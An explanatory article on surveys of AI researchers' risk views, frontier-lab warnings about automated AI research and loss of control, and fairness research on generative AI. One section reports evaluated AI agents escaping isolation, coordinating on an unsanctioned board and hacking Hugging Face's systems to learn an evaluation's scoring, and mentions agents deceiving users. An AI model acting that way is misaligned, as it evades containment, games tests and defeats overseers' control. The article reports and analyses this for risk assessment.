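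The rank of existential risk also depends on how finely the team divided related worries. Alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) had separate categories. Combining them with existential risk would give 12.0%, more than any single category in the table, if no answer fell into more than one of them. The combined share would be 4.0% if they overlapped as much as possible. Merging the categories about how people use AI gives a larger share, with nearly 25% of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Whatever the overlap among the first group, researchers named what people do with AI at least twice as often as the danger of advanced systems escaping control.

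### Harms chosen from a list

The UCL team also asked how, if at all, AI could negatively affect people's lives, and let respondents choose any number of answers from a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, 59% chose increased cybercrime and 47% chose reduced social interaction.

The list came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency. The public and the researchers had the same top three concerns, but the public ranked worse customer service fourth and researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth. The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Under 1% of researchers doubted that AI would have any positive impact on people's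 lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers answered a year later and came from 92 countries, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between those based in the UK and the rest.

Researchers and the public are both concerned about misinformation and personal data, but this does not show that they agree about loss of control. The list dealt with effects on people's lives, which may not bring to mind risks that seem remote or abstract.

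### How a 3% share fits with a 5% probability

The median AI Impacts respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That figure is an estimated probability, whereas the 3% in the UCL result is the share of people who named existential risk when asked about their greatest worry, so the two results don't conflict.

Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions. When asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, 40 say 1%, 30 say 5% and 30 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. When asked what worries them most, three of the 30 most pessimistic researchers name extinction, and the other 97 researchers name misuse, misinformation, jobs or something else. The share naming extinction is therefore 3%.

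The open question measures which risks are most salient to researchers, not how likely they think those risks are, so the share naming extinction and the median probability could change independently. If the 30 most pessimistic researchers all named extinction, the share would rise to 30% and the median would stay at 5%. If every researcher doubled their probability but kept the same greatest worry, the median would rise to 10% and the share would stay at 3%.

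In the UCL survey, 65% of respondents ticked the use of personal data without consent as a concern, but only 4.0% named privacy when asked for their single greatest worry. For misinformation, the share fell from 77% to 8.8%. Researchers can care about privacy without naming it as their greatest worry, and the same reasoning applies to existential risk.

Many AI Impacts respondents gave catastrophe a sizable probability, but the sample as a whole rated false information a greater concern than misaligned goals. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction.

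There is still some tension between the two results. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked risks by multiplying probability by harm would find it hard to put fake news first. Most researchers therefore either do not choose their greatest worry this way or do not hold their probability estimates very firmly. Both seem plausible, because people tend to worry about what they can already see, and many respondents may never have put a number on the risk of catastrophe before. A survey that asked the same people for a probability, their confidence in it and their greatest worry would help to separate these explanations.

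### What the UCL result corrects

The open answers in the UCL survey are good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, though headlines about the 5% figure could leave readers thinking otherwise. Karanam makes this narrower claim, calling the results a corrective to media hype about existential risk.

The UCL findings do not correct the 5% figure, because the UCL team never asked for a probability. O'Donovan and colleagues separately object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for a probability reveals little about how uncertain or divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The first point is reasonable, since expertise in building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on society, and AI Impacts itself warns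 that the forecasts are unreliable. The second is harder to defend, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and most of their eleven scenarios had nothing to do with extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, a phrase they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Many researchers appear to expect very powerful AI but to worry more about the people who will use it than about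 the technology itself.

The answers are also old for such a fast-moving subject. The survey closed in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It also came before agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers might name control more often today, but nobody has repeated the UCL question. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they are not a sample of the field. The probability survey closest in time to the UCL survey is the 2024 AI Impacts wave. The full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests earlier forecast dates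 but doesn't show whether the 5% median moved.

### High risks and high benefits together

In the UCL survey, 33% of researchers said that AI's benefits and risks are roughly equal, which could mean that they think both are small or both are enormous. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard distinguished between these views in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis to group those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, at 40.9%, was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were simply positive. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% positive.

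This helps explain how researchers can be more optimistic than the public and still take severe risks seriously. The 9% in the UCL survey who think the risks outweigh the benefits do not include researchers who see severe risks but even larger benefits.

In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This suggests another reason why so few researchers put existential risk first, since someone who expects AGI only after a future breakthrough has reason to worry about misinformation before that. The result is compatible with the UCL finding that 51% consider AGI inevitable, because the UCL question didn't specify a date or method.

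The members were also asked about priorities, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Most therefore favored caution, but the result doesn't show which risks they had in mind.

### Familiarity with safety research

Perhaps researchers rarely name loss of control because they do not know the arguments for worrying about it. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), a survey of 111 people with a graduate-level background or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, UK, that Field was also taking part in.

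Most respondents (77%) agreed with the general statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Some people also use "catastrophic" for risks other than loss of control. One respondent complained that people overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and inequality.

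Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the term for Russell's point that systems with very different goals will all try to keep running. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. For scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, the figures were 58% and 23%. Many were also unfamiliar with specialized machine learning terms. For example, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Zhang and colleagues found moderate familiarity with AI safety in the 2019 survey, but they asked about the concept as a whole.

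Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and think the risks are overstated. People in the second expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

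The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). The 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight but trusted the off switch amount to three or four respondents. Recruiting from a safety fellowship also added people who were both knowledgeable and worried, which strengthens the correlation. The averages that Field reports for safety researchers could all have come from a group of just seven. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

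Field also ran an experiment on whether reading about risk changes respondents' views. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short text. Each respondent was randomly assigned a passage by Russell on alignment, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the different texts had similar effects. Because respondents read for only a few minutes, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of knowing the literature.

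## Warnings about loss of control from staff of frontier AI companies

Most of the researchers in these surveys answered anonymously, and the questions were usually about the dangers of AI in general. In 2025 and 2026, employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems gave more specific warnings, many under their own names. They expected AI to take over AI research, and they feared that systems would then improve faster than anyone could learn to control them.

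### Interviews about automated AI research

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who had run the survey on familiarity with safety research, and two colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about this prospect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seven of the 25 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one of these companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Since only 16 of the 25 were not academics, at least four of the 20 who identified this risk were academics, so the concern was not confined to companies.

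Not all 20 participants were worried about losing control. The most common reason for concern, raised in 18 of the interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other AI risk. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand, regulate or control it. In six, they feared that people would lose their jobs or their relevance, and in six they raised the concentration of power. Someone who fears that one company will use automated research to gain a permanent lead is worried about who controls AI, which is a different concern from humans losing control of it.

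The sample also favored people who already took the subject seriously. Of the 182 researchers the team invited, 25 accepted. Seven of them had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. If none of the 157 others shared the view of the 20, only 11% of those invited would have held it. Participants had also spent much of a 40-to-60-minute interview discussing automated research before the interviewer asked how it compared with other AI risks. Researchers in the UCL survey named their greatest worry without that discussion first.

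Almost all participants accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible, and only two clearly dismissed it. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth.

Participants offered several explanations for this divide. One former company researcher said that insiders had watched progress overturn earlier objections. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate. Company staff are the better guides if experience explains the divide, but their agreement is weaker evidence if recruitment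 explains it. Interviewing the same people before and after they moved from a university to a company would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### From self-improvement to loss of control

The argument that connects recursive self-improvement to loss of control has four premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do most or all of the work of AI researchers.
2. Better systems will then do better research, so progress will accelerate.
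3. Methods for understanding, monitoring and correcting AI systems will not keep up.
4. Some of the resulting systems will act against people's intentions, in ways that people cannot reverse.

Skeptics can reject any of these. On whether AI can do the research, 15 of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that even experts struggle to predict which ideas will change a field, so a model has little to learn this skill from.

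This objection has weakened since 2025. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that recursive self-improvement was long an abstract idea, but that the abilities of current systems in programming, mathematics and research make it seem plausible. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. This figure measures how much work the agents do, and people may still be choosing the problems.

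Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI works twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work because researchers have already found the easy ones. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. Each step takes *q* = 0.75 times as long as the one before, so the total time for any number of steps stays below

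12/(1 − *q*) = 48 months.

This is an intelligence explosion in its simplest form. If each improvement instead took 2.5 times as much work as the last, *q* would be 1.25 and the steps would get longer, taking 12 months, then 15, then almost 19. AI would still be improving itself, but progress would slow down.

Skeptics who point to limited resources are in effect arguing that *q* will not stay below 1. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five, although some participants thought engineers could overcome the shortage of computing power. A system that thinks twice as fast may not get results twice as fast, because it may have to wait for experiments to run on real machines.

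The claim that control will fall behind does not require an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses it as a gap between the capability of AI systems and people's capacity to control them:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

If *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>, the gap widens, even if the growth is smooth. The paper also points out that a widening gap may still be small and may never reach a dangerous size. Its formula makes the strong assumption that both quantities can be measured on one fixed scale. A company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected self-improvement to be gradual, and objected to the idea that "one day somebody will try it and get it working". Gradual change would give people more time to respond, but they would still have to use it. Much also depends on whether automated researchers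 can speed up work on control as much as work on capabilities.

AI capabilities could outpace our ability to control them without causing lasting harm. If AI is a controllable tool, as many people in Field's 2025 survey believed, faster research produces better tools. Those who disagree usually rely on Russell's argument about self-preservation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that recursive improvement could amplify the risk of an existential catastrophe but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. It is therefore consistent to expect slow progress and still worry about control, or to expect explosive progress and be optimistic. Conitzer argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, which is a reason to treat people's probability estimates as personal judgments.

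### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a "real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

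This is a narrower request than a pause. The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown or specify what should trigger one. A researcher who thinks current development is safe enough could sign as a precaution.

The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386. The signatories included many of the people in charge of the research: Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet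 Sekhon.

According to the statement, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, even though executives who want a slower pace could presumably slow their own companies. Conitzer uses game theory to analyze the similar problem of how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice.

Whether an agreement to wait needs penalties depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. In an invented example, two companies can each race or wait. Each gets 4 if both wait, 2 if both race, and 1 if it waits while the other races. If racing alone is worth 3, each company prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait, so a reliable way of checking on each other could be enough. If racing alone is worth 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement would need penalties. The signatories'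 request for "technical and governance tools" covers both cases, but penalties are much harder to arrange between countries.

The signatories' personal comments gave different reasons for supporting the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, saw US support as vital to the liberties of the free world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, agreed with the description of the problem but warned that a badly designed effort could make things worse. The signatures therefore show broad support for being able to slow down, but they do not show that all the signatories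 rank loss of control first.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The statement came soon after a security incident, although it does not mention any particular incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) linked the employees' request to the security scare in its headline.

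Accounts of the later warnings also emphasize incidents. Common Dreams mentions reports of AI agents escaping human control, hacking into outside computer systems and deceiving users. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, links the chief executives' calls for a slowdown to the hacking incidents and to a resignation at Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says that incidents and researchers' warnings together moved the risk of self-improving AI from an abstract subject to the center of public debate.

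The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that existing containment methods can fail, which supports the premise that control is falling behind. It is not evidence that automated research will accelerate, and the agents do not seem to have been seeking power. According to METR, they appeared to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. That is closer to cheating in an exam than to attempting a takeover, but the same behavior would be much harder to contain in a more capable system.

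### The September warnings

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", an essay on the dangers of continuing AI development at the current pace. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and called on governments to make international coordination a top priority. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, the essay predicts recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results. Mowshowitz also paraphrases Pachocki as arguing that companies can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it toward self-improvement.

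Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that many colleagues privately feared that such systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon criticized two specific companies, whereas Pachocki had called for limits on an industry-wide race.

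Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, a statement that CBS News put in its headline. Common Dreams adds that the estimate covered the next decade and that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, so the warning was about later systems. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

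On 9 September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He sees a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He makes the argument from self-improvement, that once AI can do all of AI research, better training methods directly increase the number and quality of automated researchers, who can then find still better methods. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the capabilities for full automation within 18 months. Christiano thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years, and called the evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

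In November, Christiano, an OpenAI board member, also estimated the risk of an AI takeover, putting it at about 10% for the following year (Constantin, 2026). He said of the companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". His position goes further than *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for the means to slow down.

Hubinger and Christiano both arrived at about 10%, but their estimates are far apart. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean an annual risk of

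1 − 0.9<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 1.05%.

Christiano's figure for a single year is nearly ten times as high. If that 10% annual risk continued for a decade, the total would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Neither Christiano nor Hubinger has said that the risk is constant, and Hubinger gave only a lower bound. They were also estimating different events, since AI could take over without killing everyone. Newspaper readers who see "10%" in both headlines could easily miss these differences.

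A 10% estimate was not new among AI researchers either, but the AI Impacts survey's question about extremely bad outcomes set no deadline. Hubinger and Christiano gave time frames in which they thought the disaster could happen, which makes their warnings more urgent than the same percentage in the survey.

### Information, interests and selection

Employees of these companies use models before release, see failed safety tests and know what their colleagues plan to build next, so they are better placed than other researchers to judge how soon AI will automate research and how well current safeguards work. This knowledge helps less in judging whether the outcome would be extinction, which also depends on how governments, rival companies and the public respond. Outsiders cannot easily check claims that rest on internal results, such as Pachocki's forecast. Checking may become harder if companies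 keep models capable of AI research to themselves, as half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected (the paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25).

The same employees have a stake in what the public believes. A warning that a product may soon become uncontrollable also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and new rules could burden smaller rivals more than established companies. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that some experts question the calls for a slowdown and that China has dismissed them as a "Cold War tactic". In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls the companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

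These interests do not all favor alarm, though. A real slowdown would delay products and revenue, and many employees stand to gain from their company's success. Self-promotion is a less convincing explanation for Coxon, who gave up his job, than for an executive who warns about the race while still competing in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who urge governments and rivals to impose restraint because they feel unable to slow down safely on their own. Their appeals could reflect sincere fear, but also a wish to look responsible without giving anything up. A company's willingness to accept limits that hurt its own business would be better evidence of sincerity than another statement.

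The number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* does not show what share of staff agreed with it, because those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign and some who agreed may have kept quiet. Employees may also find it easier to sign when their chief executive already has.

It is also hard to tell how much of the concern was new, but the public warnings of 2026 probably combined older worries with a shift in expectations about timing. Company researchers told Field and colleagues in 2025 that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged them to. Coxon's remark about private fears also suggests that some employees had worried for a while before anyone said so publicly. Christiano, however, wrote that he "now" sees a near-term risk, citing the recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. Matthew Rahtz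 of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace had been "a shock".

Frontier companies employ only part of the discipline, and their staff may be unusual. Two people interviewed by Field and colleagues said that people outside Silicon Valley are much more skeptical about an intelligence explosion, and one of the two was describing people in China. However, the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 suggests that concern about the pace of development extends beyond company staff.

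Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a conference on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median that AI authors gave in 2023 for such a catastrophe caused by AI. A high median was to be expected, because people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to work on it or attend such a conference.

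The two figures are not fully comparable, because the question to the safety leaders did not mention AI. Some of the 25% may reflect other dangers, such as nuclear war, which one respondent mentioned. The answers also ranged from 5% to 95%, and a quarter of respondents gave 14% or less.

The same people rated whether their community should direct more or fewer resources to different risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, slightly in favor of spending less. Scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for them. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could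 consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think another was more neglected.

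## Fairness research moves from decision systems to generative AI

Staff of frontier AI companies warn mainly about future systems, whereas fairness researchers mostly study harms from systems already in use. Before ChatGPT, fairness research concentrated on decision systems, such as lending algorithms. Some fairness researchers had warned about language models well before ChatGPT, but since its release more of the research has dealt with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, speech or computer code, and it has covered more kinds of harm.

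### Warnings before ChatGPT

Most fairness work in the 2018–2021 papers from FAccT, the main fairness conference, compared outcomes between social groups. Laufer and colleagues found few papers on whether decision procedures were fair, and little on regulation. But their map of citations between papers also showed clusters on bias in computer vision and in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Language researchers were also studying bias. A 2020 review by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues covered 146 papers on bias in language technology, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025).

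Some members of the field already wanted it to address more concerns. Laufer and colleagues asked people affiliated with FAccT which values the conference should address beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. The 36 respondents' suggestions included intellectual property, sustainability, privacy, safety, and truth as opposed to misinformation. All of these later became prominent in debates about generative AI.

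The best-known early warning is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell) presented at FAccT in March 2021. They asked whether language models were becoming too big. They objected first to the energy and money that training consumes, because the people harmed by its environmental effects are often not the ones who benefit. They also argued that a huge collection of web text does not represent everyone. For example, the developers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A larger collection with the same skew is no more representative, and it is harder to inspect.

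The third objection explains the title. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and Bender and colleagues called it a "stochastic parrot" because they argued that it strings words together without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust fluent text that nobody is responsible for. The claim about meaning is the most disputed part of the paper, and it looks weaker now that language models can prove new theorems. The points about training data, energy and misplaced trust do not depend on that claim. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh these risks before building a model, and that they choose and document its training data instead of collecting whatever is on the web.

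In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published a much broader list of risks from language models. They presented a revised version, "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models", at FAccT in June 2022. It lists 21 risks in six groups: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from interacting with a humanlike system, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It separates risks that researchers had already observed, such as stereotyping, from those they only anticipated, such as damage to creative professions from models that imitate people's work.

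The Association for Computing Machinery's proceedings of that year's conference (ACM, 2022) also include a study of whether people believe news headlines written by AI, and another on representational harms (demeaning, stereotyped or missing portrayals of a group) in automatic image captions. Five months before ChatGPT, FAccT researchers had a detailed list of what could go wrong with language models, but most of the conference was about other topics.

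### A larger share of the papers

The titles of the conference's papers give a rough measure of what happened next. The table counts a paper as about generative AI if its title mentions language models, a chatbot, foundation models (another term for general-purpose AI models), generative AI, or the generation of text, images, speech or code. The 2023 titles come from *FAccT 2023* (2023) in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The 2024 titles come from ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*, excluding eight papers that the conference did not publish in full.

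| Conference | Papers | Titles on generative AI | Share | Other titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 153 | 9 | 5.9% | 144 |
| June 2024 | 167 | 27 | 16.2% | 140 |

The share of papers dealing with generative AI nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If papers in both years had been equally likely to deal with the topic, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. The 2023 conference took place only six months after ChatGPT's release, so many of its papers were probably under way before the release, and its 6% is close to a baseline. Only one title that year mentioned ChatGPT. By 2024, researchers were studying the use of language models in legal advice, maternal healthcare, comedy writing and military decisions.

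Counting papers by title is crude. It leaves out the 2024 paper "AI Art is Theft" and another on the energy that AI models use, although both are largely about generative systems. It includes a 2023 paper on masked language models, which fill in missing words instead of writing passages. Reclassifying a few such papers would change the percentages slightly but not remove the increase.

The increase is also weak evidence that fairness researchers came to see generative AI as more dangerous than decision systems. Researchers may have moved toward language models because millions of people had started to use them, or because the models were easier to study, since anyone can question a chatbot but banks usually do not share their lending algorithms. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to rate these risks, but no known survey has asked fairness scholars to do so.

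In technical research on language, by contrast, there is no sign that social bias gained ground against other problems after ChatGPT. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, tracked topics among papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main publisher in that field. Social bias peaked at 26% of the papers on limitations in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT, and then settled below 15%, though the decline was not statistically significant. The number of papers on bias may still have grown, because the whole literature on language models was expanding quickly.

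### What researchers mean by bias

Ghosh and Wilson looked at which biases researchers study. They searched ACL's archive, FAccT, and the general AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI for papers since 2014. Keyword searches returned thousands of results for NeurIPS and AAAI, so they considered only the first 250 from each. With 208 papers from ACL and 19 from FAccT, they had 727 candidates. After two rounds of reading abstracts, they kept 189 papers that examined biases about human identity in existing AI systems, or harms that those systems caused.

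Of the 189 papers, 151 (80%) covered gender bias, and 58 of those covered no other bias. Race or ethnicity came next with 57 papers (30%), followed by age with 39 (21%), religion with 36 (19%) and nationality with 25 (13%), with some papers counted in more than one category. Of the papers on gender, 138 treated it as binary. Many researchers said they did so because the available datasets had only those labels, and some used gender to test methods they expected to work on other biases. Ghosh and Wilson doubt that such methods always work on other biases. A method that makes a model fairer to women may not help people who stutter or belong to an oppressed caste, groups that only a few papers addressed.

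Most of the papers (163, or 86%) presented either a new method for reducing bias or a new benchmark (a standard test). Only 20 (11%) explained how to use the findings in a real product. Ghosh and Wilson see this as a gap between universities and industry, since commercial systems still show biases that researchers report having reduced. Many of the researchers released their code, but a company cannot tell from the code when a method is safe to use.

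These figures describe technical bias research better than FAccT. At most 19 of the 189 papers came from the conference, because the search only found papers that used particular words in their title or abstract. It would miss a legal scholar's paper on automated welfare decisions that didn't use those words. The review also pools ten years of papers, so it cannot show whether the focus on gender grew or shrank after ChatGPT.

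It also found that in 155 of the 189 papers (82%), the researchers never explained in words what they meant by bias. Of these, 61 gave examples instead, such as a translation program that translates "doctor" as male, and 94 relied entirely on a mathematical measure. The lack of a definition is less of a problem for systems that make yes-or-no decisions than for generative AI, because researchers can measure the decisions themselves.

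### Measuring fairness in a decision

Suppose a program screens job applicants. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that it selects someone, and let *A* be the group to which the person belongs. Demographic parity requires that people in groups *a* and *b* have the same chance of selection:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).

Groups are rarely selected at exactly equal rates, so hiring auditors often use the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, that is generally a sign that the procedure may be discriminatory.

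If the program selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is

0.20/0.30 ≈ 0.67,

which is below 0.8. It would have had to select at least 24 women to pass. If it had instead selected 90 men and 80 women, the gap would still be ten people, but the ratio would be 0.89 and the program would pass. Even in this simple case, the verdict depends on whether an auditor looks at the ratio or the difference.

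The rule also has a narrower meaning in law than its use in software suggests. In "The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact" (FAccT 2024), Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Jiahao Chen criticized developers of fairness tools for turning one part of discrimination law into a general test of algorithmic fairness. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but an employer may be able to justify it, and a procedure that passes the rule can still discriminate.

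Demographic parity also ignores qualifications. If more of the men in the example had the required license, equal selection rates would mean passing over some qualified men or accepting some unqualified women. Other measures therefore compare the groups' error rates among equally qualified people. Researchers disagree about which measure is right, but all the measures start from the same facts about who applied, who was selected and which group each person belonged to.

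### Why a letter has no selection rate

Now suppose managers use a chatbot to write reference letters for the same applicants. The chatbot does not select anyone, so there is no *Ŷ*. Its letters might call a woman "warm" and a man "a natural leader", or describe her achievements in less detail. Before calculating a rate, a researcher has to decide which of these features to count and how to detect them.

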